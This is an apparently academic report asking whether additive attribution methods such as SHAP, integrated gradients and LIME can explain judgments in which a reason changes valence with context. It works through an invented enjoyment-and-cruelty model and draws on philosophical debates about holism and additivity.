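# Can Attribution Methods Explain Judgments Where Reasons Change Sides with Context?

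## Judgments, features and attributions

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. For a single output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis, an attribution method gives each item of the input a number that represents how much the item contributed and in which direction. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the last decade, largely because the most accurate models had become too complicated to read directly. In most of the methods, the numbers add up to the difference between the output and some starting point.

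Sums of this kind suit judgments in which each consideration contributes independently of the others, but many judgments seem to work differently. The pleasure an act brings usually counts in its favour, yet if the act is cruel, most people think the pleasure makes it worse. Whether numbers that add up can explain such a judgment depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what readers take the numbers to mean.

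### Models, features and baselines

In this report, a model is a function that takes an input and returns a number, such as the probability that a patient has flu. A feature is one item of the input that the model uses, such as an applicant's income or a word in a text. The features in an explanation are sometimes simpler than the ones inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a text classifier may represent words as long strings of numbers, while a readable explanation has to use only the presence or absence of each word. Moral cases can also be described with yes/no features. *Morality is Contextual* (2025), a study of human moral judgments, represents each scenario as a row of ones and zeros that record whether each of a set of short statements is true of it.

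An attribution is the number that a method gives to a feature to state how much the feature contributed to one output. Measuring a contribution requires a comparison, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, build into their definition. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they tacitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. For a model, the comparison is with a baseline, an input or collection of inputs that represents the cause's absence. In image recognition, the baseline is often a plain black picture. Attributions are additive if they sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property most desirable when the output's numeric value matters, as when a model sets insurance premiums and every part of the price should be accounted for. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified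 Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods have the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present.

The choice of baseline can change how an attribution divides credit between features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Against a baseline where both are 0, each feature gets half the credit, but against one where the first is already 1, the second gets all of it. The model and its output are the same in both cases, and both attributions are correct because they explain the change from different baselines.

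Auditors usually use such numbers to check whether a model relies on things it should not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen messages right. Their explanation of one output put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. The sign of the weights did not matter here, since any weight at all on "Posting" is a fault.

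Other audits need more than that. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager, Herbert, whose hiring software leaves a Black applicant, April, out of the top three, though he had put her there himself. The software may be discriminating, or it may have found a pattern he missed: her grades, foreign language and work abroad would each favour hiring her, but applicants with all three tend to leave quickly for better jobs. A negative number beside "speaks a foreign language" would fit either a bug or this pattern, so Herbert has to know how the facts worked together to settle his disagreement with the software.

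### What moved the output, what would change it, what would justify it

Someone who asks why a model produced a certain output may want to know what led to it, what would change it, or what would justify it, and only the first two are questions about the model.

Under US credit law, a lender that refuses an applicant must state its principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests finding them by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with an average, taken either over applicants who passed at or just above the minimum or over all applicants. In attribution terms, these averages are two possible baselines. A counterfactual explanation instead looks for the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision, for example $5,000 more in income. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations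 and Principal Reasons*, describe principal reasons as telling applicants which factors dominated, and counterfactuals as telling them what to do next. They warn that this advice can hide the rationale, so that an applicant told that a little more income would have changed the decision may never learn that it depended largely on race. Principal reasons can also omit the direction of a factor, since the guidance lets a lender cite "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or too long.

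"What would change it" can refer to changing a feature in the model's input or changing it in the world. Editing the input leaves the other features as they are, whereas a change in the world may alter them too. For example, a person who raises her income by finding a new job also resets her length of employment, which may count against her in the model. An attribution concerns the edit to the input. Sarpong and Commey regard mistaking attributions for causal effects in the world as a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

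European law has requirements that bear on both questions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute between the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet and a customer who had asked about the logic of an automated assessment. The court held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". According to the data-protection site datenschutz-notizen, the judgment means that abstract principles and bare formulas are not enough, and that the information must concern the individual case, including the possible effects of different data. Financial regulators want similar explanations, but *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, concedes that deep learning and large language models are often hard to explain.

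The third question belongs to ethics, or to whatever standard governs the decision. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, the consideration on which someone acted, from a normative reason, a fact that actually favours the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who donates blood because he suspects he has an infection and wants the free test. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without any risk to the people who receive the blood. The paper also describes a transparent algorithm that ranks patients for organ transplants by sensible criteria, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. A perfect attribution for that algorithm would show exactly how much the car lowered a patient's chances, but it would not make the penalty any less arbitrary.

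Researchers disagree about whether models have anything like motivating reasons. Baum and colleagues deliberately use the term in a thin sense, for information that plays a certain role in determining the output, without implying that the system is aware of it. Babic and colleagues doubt that methods applied after the fact can recover even this much, and argue that people affected by a decision are owed a justification instead. Auditors don't need to settle this dispute to distinguish what influences a model's judgment from what would morally justify it. For example, an attribution might show that a model rates an act as worse because the agent enjoyed it. That is evidence about the model, but whether enjoyment does make such an act worse has to be argued on moral grounds, and no measurement of the model bears on it.

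### An invented example with two features

We can define the remaining terms precisely with an invented model small enough to check by hand. It uses two yes/no features, "the agent enjoys it" (P) and "it is cruel" (C), to score how acceptable an act is. Higher scores mean more acceptable.

| | Not cruel | Cruel |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does not enjoy it** | 0 | −6 |
| **Agent enjoys it** | +2 | −7 |

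The in-context effect of a feature is the change in output when that feature is added or removed and the rest of the case stays fixed. The effect of enjoyment depends on whether the act is cruel. Among acts that are not cruel, enjoyment takes the score from 0 to +2, an effect of +2. Among cruel acts, it takes the score from −6 to −7, an effect of −1. A feature's valence is whether it counts for or against the act, and a change of valence from one context to another, as happens here with enjoyment, is a reversal. Holism about reasons is the philosophical view that real reasons can reverse in this way.

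The main effect of a feature is the part of its effect that does not depend on the other features, measured from a stated baseline. Let the baseline be the act with neither feature, which scores 0. The main effect of P is then +2 and that of C is −6. Together they would put a cruel act that the agent enjoys at −4, but the model gives it −7. The missing −3 is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that is left after one has summed the separate effects. The pieces recover the whole table:

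score = 2P − 6C − 3PC,

where P and C equal 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

When the act is cruel, the effect of enjoyment is its main effect plus the interaction, 2 − 3 = −1. The reversal depends on the size of the interaction. If the interaction had been −1, enjoyment would still have added 1 to a cruel act, so its weight would have shrunk but its valence would not have changed. Cruelty subtracts 6 when the agent does not enjoy the act and 9 when the agent does, so its weight varies with context but its valence stays the same.

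Main effects depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the cruel, enjoyed act is a cruel act that nobody enjoys, the main effect of P is −1, and there is no interaction because both acts are cruel. If the baseline is a population in which all four kinds of act are equally common, the main effect of P's presence is +0.25, because acts that the agent enjoys average −2.5 and acts in general average −2.75. All of these figures correctly describe the same four scores, so the effect of enjoyment has no definite value unless the baseline and context are specified.

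*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) defines these quantities for any number of features, under other names. Its "pure" effect is a main effect, and its "full" effect is the in-context effect of removing a feature from the complete case. The paper also shows the two effects having opposite signs in a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. The model gave "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" about 0.81, against a baseline of about 0.54. The word "but" had a negative effect on its own and a positive effect in the presence of the rest of the sentence, as a reader of English would expect, since "but" here weakens "bad". Credit scoring could be another case, since Barocas and colleagues suggest that a model might count further debt against applicants with low incomes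 but in favour of those with higher incomes.

### Two opposed answers

Most discussion of additive attribution concerns three methods. The Shapley value, which Lundberg and Lee brought into wide use under the name SHAP, averages a feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features to the baseline. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case and accumulates the output's sensitivity to each feature along the way. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum of the features to those outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The first two methods produce attributions that sum exactly to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the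 baseline, while LIME's may do so only approximately.

For the cruel act that the agent enjoys, each of these methods gives two numbers, one for P and one for C, but the table needed three: +2, −6 and −3. This is the simplest reason to conclude that additive methods cannot represent such judgments. The requirements that Baum and colleagues set for a good explanation support the same conclusion. It should state which facts served as reasons, how strong each reason was, and which facts were modifiers, meaning facts that change the valence or weight of another reason and need not be reasons themselves. In one of their cases, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The bribe may cancel her degree as a reason to hire her, or count against her in its own right, or do both, and Herbert might accept one of these roles and reject the other. A single number for the bribe would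 not distinguish these roles. Baum and colleagues treat LIME's output as only a useful starting point for an explanation in terms of reasons.

The opposite answer is that additive methods can represent these judgments if people read the numbers correctly. These attributions are local, meaning that each is calculated for a single case. Additivity constrains only the sum within that case, so the number for enjoyment in a cruel act need not match the number for enjoyment in a harmless one. Babic and colleagues criticize LIME because the coefficients it gives to Steve, who was refused a loan, would not be the same for another applicant, Stacey. That is a fair complaint against anyone who presents Steve's coefficients as the lender's general policy. It is a weaker objection to the numbers themselves, because if the force of a consideration depends on its context, numbers that stayed the same from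 Steve to Stacey would be wrong. On this view, the real danger is that readers will misinterpret the result. Someone who takes the number for enjoyment to be the difference that enjoyment made to this cruel act can be wrong even about its sign.

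## What it is for a reason to change sides

In an invented table, enjoyment counts against a cruel act only because whoever made the table wrote −7 instead of −4. Jonathan Dancy is the philosopher best known for arguing that real reasons can also change sides with context. He does so in *Moral Reasons* (1993), *Ethics without Principles* (2004) and, more briefly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*. According to his holism about reasons, a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason against it. Atomists reply that a reason has the same valence in every case.

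Dancy's definition of holism covers both reasons that lose their force and reasons that change sides. Reasons that lose their force are enough to establish holism, so a person can be a holist without believing that any reason changes sides.

### The cat and the book

Berker (2007) gives two standard examples in *Particular Reasons*. The pleasure an agent would get from an act usually favours doing it, but when Tyler tortures a cat for fun, his pleasure allegedly counts against the act. Having borrowed a book usually gives the borrower a reason to return it to the lender, but allegedly gives no such reason if the lender stole the book. Berker is a critic of Dancy, and both uses of "allegedly" are his. The cat is also Berker's example. In Dancy's version, which Berker cites in the seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (Harvard University, 2013), a boy called Little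 Joe squishes worms for fun in the rain.

Only the cat example is a reversal. Once we learn that the lender stole the book, the fact that it was borrowed no longer favours returning it, but doesn't count against returning it either. There may well be a reason to keep the book from the thief, for instance that it belongs to a library, but that reason comes from the theft and would apply equally to someone who had found the book on a bench.

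Dancy's clearest examples of reversal concern belief. Normally, a thing's looking red is a reason to believe that it is red. For someone who knows he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy insists that the appearance then gives this person no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, so there is nothing to outweigh. In *ethics without principles*, an interview with Marshall, he gives the example of a gun found in the butler's cupboard. The gun is evidence of the butler's guilt, but if it looks planted, it is evidence of his innocence.

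Examples like these are harder to dismiss than the cat, since they don't rely on moral intuition. Dancy uses them to argue for holism in ethics. If reasons for belief can reverse, he finds it incredible that moral reasons should follow a different logic. Berker doubts this step. Some philosophers would say that knowing about the drug supplies an extra reason against "red", which outweighs the appearance rather than reversing it. How far the example generalizes is also unclear, since it is much harder to imagine a drug that would reverse someone's reason to believe that she exists. The belief cases make it plausible that some reasons reverse. They don't show that all reasons can, but a few reversals are enough to raise the problem for additive attributions.

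### How other facts change a reason

Dancy calls a fact that counts for an action a favourer, and one that counts against it a disfavourer. In the interview with Marshall, he compares modifiers to a theatre's backstage staff, who make it possible for the actors to perform but do not perform themselves.

An enabler is a fact that another fact needs in order to be a reason. Having promised to do something favours doing it, but only if the promise wasn't made under duress. The absence of duress is an enabler, but it doesn't itself favour doing the thing, just as it doesn't favour the countless other acts that nobody has been pressed to promise. A disabler stops a fact from being a reason, as the theft does with the borrowing. An intensifier strengthens a reason. If a woman is in trouble, that is a reason to help her, and being the only other person around perhaps makes it a stronger one. Berker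 suggests adding "flippers", which turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. Cruelty would be a flipper in the cat case. It is also a disfavourer in its own right, so a single fact can be one reason and modify another.

An attenuator weakens a reason, and is easily confused with a disabler. Schroeder (2008), in *holism, weight, and undercutting*, discusses a witness who sees Tom Grabit leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt and scurry off. This is a good reason to believe that Tom stole a book. If Tom has an identical twin, many philosophers judge that what the witness saw is no reason to believe it. Schroeder then adds a third identical sibling. Concluding that Tom is the thief would be even worse with three candidates than with two, so the sighting must still have had some force in the case of the twins. He thinks philosophers judge otherwise because people usually care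 only about weighty reasons, and so tend to describe a weak one as no reason at all.

The stolen book may be such a case, in which having borrowed the book is still a very weak reason to return it. Schroeder's argument is a weaker objection to the cat example, because it explains why people overlook a weak reason for something but not why they would mistake it for a reason against.

All these changes can be written as in-context effects. Three scores from the invented table stay fixed here: 0 for an act with neither feature, +2 for enjoyment alone and −6 for cruelty alone. What happens to enjoyment as a reason then depends entirely on the fourth score, for an act with both features.

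| What happens to enjoyment when the act is cruel | Score with both features | Effect of enjoyment, not cruel | Effect of enjoyment, cruel | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cruelty only outweighs it** | −4 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| **Cruelty intensifies it** | −3 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| **Cruelty weakens it** | −5 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| **Cruelty disables it** | −6 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| **Cruelty reverses it** | −7 | +2 | −1 | −3 |

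The act that is both cruel and enjoyed gets a negative score in every row, so one has to compare it with an equally cruel act that the agent does not enjoy to tell which pattern holds. An enabler fits the same scheme with the effects in the opposite order, since the feature makes a difference only when the enabler is present.

A reason disappears when the interaction exactly cancels its main effect, and reverses when the interaction has the opposite sign and is larger. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, similarly describe a switch of valence as a decline in strength that passes through zero. Atomists can often accept that a reason's weight changes with context, and on this view a reversal is an extreme case of such a change.

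Cruelty lowers the score by itself in this table, but a pure modifier doesn't have to. For example, handing over a book might score 0 if nobody borrowed it and +3 if somebody did, but 0 in both cases if there was an earlier theft. The theft then affects the total only by removing the 3 points that borrowing would otherwise add.

### Is the reason really a fuller fact?

A utilitarian who thinks that pleasure is always good can deny the intuition behind the cat example and say that Tyler's pleasure is the one good thing about a horrible act. They can add that people find this hard to accept because they are judging the terrible character that Tyler's enjoyment reveals, rather than his act. This view matches the row of the table where cruelty only outweighs the enjoyment. Berker finds such denials plausible for only a few of Dancy's cases, including pleasure in cruelty. A score for "how acceptable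 the act is" may therefore contain a reversal for one person but not for another, depending on whether they count the agent's character as part of the act.

Atomists who share Dancy's intuition can say instead that he has misdescribed the reason. In the first half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity explains that the two sides can agree about when a person has a reason and still disagree about what the reason is. Both can accept that enjoyment favours going to the pub but doesn't favour torturing a cat. Dancy holds that the reason to go to the pub is that it would be enjoyable, while the atomist holds that the reason is that it would be non-sadistically enjoyable. This fuller fact never changes sides because it is never true of the torture.

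The main argument for counting the fuller fact as the reason is that a reason should be enough to favour the act. If enjoyment can be present without favouring anything, enjoyment alone can't be the whole reason. Joseph Raz reaches the same conclusion from the premise that nothing about value is arbitrary. Some difference between the pub and the torture must explain why enjoyment matters differently in each, and Raz thinks that whatever explains this must belong to the reasons. Ridge and McKeever, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), count Brad Hooker among the philosophers who hold such a view. If favourers, enablers and the absence of disablers are all parts of one "whole reason", Dancy's distinction between them is unnecessary.

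Dancy replies that the atomist confuses what favours an act with the conditions that enable it to do so. Starting from "I promised", the atomist adds "and the act is not immoral", then "and nobody forced the promise out of me", with no obvious place to stop. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy says the result is no longer a reason but an elaborate guarantee that there is a reason somewhere inside it. The promise favours the act, and the added clauses only ensure that it does.

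Berker doesn't think this settles the matter. An atomist never agreed that the absence of duress was a mere enabler, so accusing her of mixing enablers with reasons begs the question. He also doubts that the list would be very long, since he finds it hard to think of more than three or four enablers, or enablers of enablers, for any of Dancy's cases.

Cullity offers Dancy a better defence, based on what reasons are for. A reason must be something that could move a rational person who knew the facts, so she must be able to cite it when explaining to herself why she acted. What belongs in an explanation depends on what is normal. If the trees beside a vineyard usually flower before the harvest, their failure to flower may explain why birds ate so many grapes this year. It explains nothing if the trees never flower that early, even if flowers would have kept the birds away. Similarly, the harmlessness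 of the enjoyment is not part of an ordinary person's reason for going to the pub, although the enjoyment would not have given her a reason to go if it had been malicious.

This defence works only if reasons are understood as considerations that people could act on. Roger Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?* (2007), sees this as the main difficulty for a moderate holism, because a justification can also be understood as a complete explanation of why an act is right, and the atomist's fuller fact is then the natural candidate for the reason. The dispute seems to be partly about which of these two things to call a reason, when both are legitimate. An auditor can leave the dispute open but has to know which kind of fact a feature records, because that determines whether any reversal appears.

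### What redescription costs

Replacing "the agent enjoys it" with "the agent enjoys it, and it is harmless" does not quite reproduce the invented model. Harmless enjoyment would add 2 and cruelty would subtract 6, which puts the cruel act that the agent enjoys at −6. The model's score is −7. The new feature has turned a reversal into a case of disabling, because it allows enjoyment to stop counting for an act but not to start counting against it. To recover the last point, the atomist needs another feature, "the agent enjoys its cruelty". The formula is then

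score = 2E − 6C − S,

where E stands for harmless enjoyment, C for cruelty and S for enjoyment of cruelty. This has no interactions, and no feature in it ever changes valence. It still contains three numbers, however, and enjoyment now appears as two features where there used to be one.

Each added modifier complicates the atomist's account. If modifiers can only disable a reason, the atomist needs just one feature, with a clause for each modifier. If they can also reverse the reason or change its weight, the atomist may need a separate version of the feature for every combination of modifiers. Two yes/no modifiers give up to four versions, and ten give up to 1,024. Berker's three or four give at most sixteen, which an auditor could still read.

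Longer descriptions also fit fewer cases. Ridge and McKeever mention the worry that whole reasons would seldom recur, which makes it hard to say that people act on them. McNaughton and Rawling describe the extreme case, in which a reason includes all of its circumstances. Such a reason can't occur in any other circumstances, so holism is false only because no reason ever appears twice. Hooker (2013), in *Introduction*, summarizes a milder version of the point from A. W. Price, that the more modifiers a reason includes, the less plausible it is that further information could reverse it.

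The word "harmless" is also a problem. Cullity notes that ruling out sadism is not enough, because other pleasures are objectionable too, such as watching harm without malice or destroying things for fun. The only short description that rules them all out may be an evaluative one, such as "morally permissible enjoyment". Someone would then have to make part of the moral judgment before the model's input is complete.

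### Reasons that may never reverse

Crisp's own objection is that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. Doing what one enjoys is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel, and a lie is sometimes dishonest and sometimes not. On this view, the ultimate reasons are prudence, cruelty and dishonesty, and these always count the same way. Dancy disagrees. He says it may be considerate to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow, but that hardly favours doing it, and a cruel response may sometimes be exactly what a situation calls for. The torturer example is persuasive, but here again the reason loses its force and does not change sides. Cullity instead objects that people rarely act on Crisp's ultimate reasons. For example, someone goes to the pub because she would enjoy it, not because it would be prudent.

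Even if Crisp is right, his argument does not rule out reversals among less basic facts. A model that receives "the agent enjoys it" as an input has to treat that input differently in different cases, whether or not some deeper feature would always count on the same side.

Several philosophers have proposed reasons that never vary. Crisp's example is the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being. Chappell (2005), in a review of *Ethics without Principles*, suggests the killing of an innocent person, and argues that if this counts against every such act, it would be an astonishing coincidence unless some general rule explained it. Berker reports that Dancy himself has conceded that there may be a "privileged few" such reasons, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain.

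McNaughton and Rawling defend a similar example, that an act would cause someone else undeserved harm, against an objection. Suppose a man threatens to harm several innocent people unless you harm one. Then the fact that your act would cause undeserved harm seems to favour it. They answer that this fact counts for the act, because the harm is a means of preventing more harm, but also counts against it, as it always does. So a case where a fact also counts the other way is not enough to refute the claim that it is an invariant reason. An atomist can give the same answer about any apparent reversal, since a net effect of −1 could be the sum of an old reason for the act and a stronger new one against it.

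Cullity defends weak particularism about reasons, the view that some considerations change valence and others never do. He argues that facts like "I would enjoy this" can change valence because they mention a state without specifying its object. Enjoyment, interest, a promise and a law can each be directed at something good or bad, so what they favour depends on their object. Once the description includes a bad enough object, the valence is fixed. He argues that inflicting suffering on others for one's own enjoyment always counts against an act, and even always makes it wrong. Someone who has to hurt a megalomaniac to save the world should do it for that reason and not for fun.

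This is close to the feature S in the redescribed formula, and it makes weak particularism the most plausible of these positions. Weak particularism allows the reversal that people recognize in the cat case, without the implausible consequence that every fact about cruelty or pain could change sides in a strange enough story. It also suggests looking for reversals in a model among features that record an attitude or a commitment but not its object.

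### Default valence and the choice of baseline

Strong versions of holism imply that pain and the colour of someone's shoelaces can each be a reason in the right context, and that neither has to be. They therefore have trouble explaining why pain seems to matter more. Dancy answers that some considerations are default reasons, which "arrive switched on" and give a reason unless something prevents it. Pain counts against an act by default. It can count in favour, for example when it is part of an athletic achievement, but then something has to explain why.

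McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that this distinction can't be a deep fact about the reasons themselves. If a default reason is one that needs no enabler, then no reason to act is a default reason, since every reason to act requires that the person be able to act. Dancy could set aside the enablers that all reasons share and count only the more specific ones. But on the view that pleasure is a reason unless it is sadistic, one can call sadism a disabler, which makes pleasure a default reason, or call the absence of sadism an enabler, which means it isn't one. McKeever and Ridge think these descriptions differ only in wording, and that only a pragmatic version of the distinction survives.

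The invented model shows the same ambiguity in numbers. Suppose that its designer records whether an act is harmless (N) instead of whether it is cruel (C), so that N is 1 exactly when C is 0. The four scores stay the same, but the formula becomes

score = −6 − P + 6N + 3PN.

Enjoyment (P) now has a main effect of −1 instead of +2, and harmlessness reverses it. If the default valence of a feature is the sign of its main effect, then that valence depends on which cases the designer treats as the starting point. Most enjoyable things people do are harmless, so there can be good practical grounds for starting from harmless acts and treating cruelty as the exception. But this is a judgment about what is normal, and a different population of cases could justify the opposite choice.

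### Reversals without exceptions to the rules

Dancy once took holism to show that there are no true moral principles. This would matter for explanation, because a judgment that followed no principle could hardly be summarized. In his interview with Marshall, he acknowledges that McKeever and Ridge persuaded him that the inference fails. Reasons can depend on context in a way that itself follows a rule. Their example is Kant, who accepted moral principles but was arguably a holist about happiness. On this reading, he thought that the happiness an act would produce favours it only when both the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law.

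Dancy has since argued that if holism is true, any exceptionless principles would be "cosmic accidents". Ridge and McKeever reply in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this depends on what goodness is, which holism doesn't settle. If goodness were simply the property of being a non-malicious pleasure, the principle that pleasure is good unless it is malicious would not be an accident.

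A model's scores certainly follow a rule. The formula for the invented model gives the right score for all four acts, and enjoyment changes sides within it.

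## Two senses in which reasons can be additive

A rule for combining reasons can be regular without being a simple sum. To say where the adding happens, Berker distinguishes three levels. The bottom level consists of facts about an act, such as that it would break a promise or give someone pleasure. These facts give rise to the middle level, the reasons, each of which has a valence (for or against the act) and a weight. The top level is the overall verdict that the act is right or wrong. Berker calls the rule that leads from the reasons to the verdict the "combinatorial function."

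"Reasons are additive" can be a claim about either step. As a claim about the lower step, it means that a given fact always supplies a reason of the same valence and weight, whatever else is true, which is the strict form of atomism. As a claim about the upper step, it means that the verdict depends on the sum of the reasons present in the case, however their weights were determined. I will call this second claim summation. Both claims hold in utilitarianism, as Berker formulates it. A given amount of pleasure always counts equally in favour of an act, a given amount of pain always counts equally against it, and the right act is the one with the highest total.

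W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, seems to have accepted summation without strict atomism. He thought that breaking a promise always counts against an act, but that how heavily it counts depends on the circumstances, and that no general rule fixes the amount. Reasons can also be summed when their valence changes with context. Suppose that in the invented model cruelty always counts −6, while enjoyment counts +2 in a harmless act and −1 in a cruel one. The sums then equal the model's scores exactly. Tucker's *A Holist Balance Scale* defends the image of weighing reasons on a kitchen scale against Dancy's complaint that it is far too atomistic. A scale only has to add up what is on it now, even if the same fact weighed something different yesterday.

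Atomism can also hold without summation. Suppose that every reason has a fixed weight, but the verdict depends only on the weightiest one. Having promised to visit a friend in hospital always counts +3, and cheering someone up always counts +2. A visit that keeps the promise and cheers the friend up scores 3 rather than 5, even though both reasons still have their full weight.

### Smith, Jones and the bathtub

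Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls this a contrast argument and objects to the way it generalizes from one pair of cases. The best-known example comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. With the assumption that Kagan identifies written in, and following the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the argument runs:

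1. The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor has genuine moral relevance, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor.
4. Therefore, killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Some critics reject the first two premises. Scott Hill points out that Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life, so the two may not be morally equal.

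Kagan objects to the third premise, which he traces to what he calls the Additive Assumption, that the status of an act is the sum of the positive and negative effects of the individual factors. He replies that someone could describe another pair of cases, matched just as carefully, in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. If contrast arguments are valid, the two pairs together prove that killing both is and isn't worse in itself than letting die. Kagan also asks why the effects should add up rather than, say, multiply.

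The premise can fail when factors multiply. Suppose killing has a badness of 10 and letting die a badness of 4, and each figure is multiplied by 1 if the victim is innocent and by 0 if he is attacking the agent. Killing is then worse by 6 when the victim is innocent, but no worse when he is an attacker. A philosopher who compared only cases of self-defence would wrongly conclude that the distinction between killing and letting die never matters.

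But the premise can fail even if every verdict is a sum. If killing has a weight of −10 in one context and 0 in another, it can make a large difference in the first pair of cases and none in the second, without any multiplication. The contrast argument therefore needs strict atomism as well as summation, and the word "separate" in the Additive Assumption expresses that atomism. Kamm rejects atomism directly, with the principle that a property can behave differently in different contexts.

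Warren Quinn gives a different explanation of why killing might matter without making Smith worse than Jones. In his view, killing is harder to justify than letting die, but when neither has a justification, both can be equally bad. Similarly, he argues, the right to keep the police out of one's home is easier to override than the right to keep out other citizens, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no less wrong than one by another citizen.

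A contrast argument has the same form as a common test of models, in which an auditor changes an applicant's race in one file and checks whether the score changes. If the score stays the same, race has an in-context effect of zero, meaning that it made no difference to that applicant's score with the other inputs held fixed. This result would show that the model ignores race only if race had the same effect in every file.

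### Explaining the exceptions away

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends additivity for things that matter ultimately, rather than those that matter only as means or evidence. He explains apparent failures of additivity by identifying a further value. For example, he likes riding his bike and likes listening to music, but dislikes doing both at once because he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing. He also considers a view often ascribed to Kant, that happiness is good in a virtuous person but not in a vicious one, and explains the difference by the further value of people getting what they deserve.

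For Schwarz, additivity really requires separability, which means that swapping one component of a situation for another must always change the total in the same direction. Under certain technical conditions, separability guarantees that one can assign the components numbers that sum to the total. If a swap sometimes improves things and sometimes makes them worse, he concludes that nobody has yet found all the relevant components. This repeats the atomist's search for a fuller fact, with "getting what one deserves" in place of "the agent enjoys its cruelty". Schwarz regards additivity as a constraint on how to think about value systematically, and he accepts that it is compatible with any values, since in the worst case one can treat the entire situation as a single component.

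Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, proves a related result that shows how little a correct sum guarantees. Whatever values one gives to complete situations, there are values for their parts that add up to them, where a part is any less specific proposition that the situation makes true. The proof includes a formula, which also works for the invented model. The cruel act that the agent enjoys has three basic parts:

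- It is not an act with neither feature (−11/3).
- It is not an act that is enjoyed without being cruel (−17/3).
- It is not an act that is cruel without being enjoyed (+7/3).

These sum to −7, and the same procedure recovers the other three scores. So the reversal has an additive account, but that account does not show how enjoyment affected the judgment.

Brown anticipates the complaint that it is cheating to work backwards from the totals, because the values of the parts were supposed to explain the value of the whole. He replies that he is asking only whether additivity rules out any values, and that the explanatory version of the doctrine is very implausible anyway. Someone who offers an attribution can't give this reply, because an attribution is supposed to explain the output.

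### Both, either, or exactly one

Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that fixed weights fail even for some ordinary judgments. The model he criticizes gives each factor a fixed weight, which counts for an act if the factor is present and against it if the factor is absent. One ought to do the act if the total is above zero or, in a more lenient version, at least zero.

Suppose you are meeting a secret agent in a pub, and you know only that she will have a grey trenchcoat and a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament badge. You should believe that the woman in the corner is the agent only if she has both. By contrast, you should believe that your teenage son smoked marijuana at a party if he smells of it, is visibly high, or both.

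The difficulty arises when one factor is present and the other is absent. If the weights are *a* and *b*, the total is *a* − *b* when only the first is present and *b* − *a* when only the second is. These totals have opposite signs unless both are zero. A judgment that requires both factors needs a "no" in each situation, while a judgment that requires only one needs a "yes" in each. The model can therefore give the same answer in both situations only if both totals are zero. It can then represent the judgment about the son if zero counts as enough, or the one about the agent if it doesn't, but not both.

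Statistical models can easily avoid this limit, because a linear model normally includes a constant. With weights of 1, a constant of −1 makes the total positive only if both factors are present, and a constant of +1 makes it positive if either is. Keeling considers adding such a term but argues that it does not solve the problem for the theory of reasons.

Another of his examples is harder for a model to represent. A bomb that could destroy all life on Earth will go off if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are up, and a villain in each city, unaware of the other, is trying to flip the switch there at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. Each villain's success is therefore a reason to panic if the other fails and a reason for relief if the other succeeds, which is a reversal. A linear model with fixed weights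 can't represent this, even with a constant. In such a model, the totals for "both succeed" and "neither succeeds" have the same sum as the totals for "only London" and "only Chicago". But the first two totals would have to be negative and the other two positive, so the sums can't be equal.

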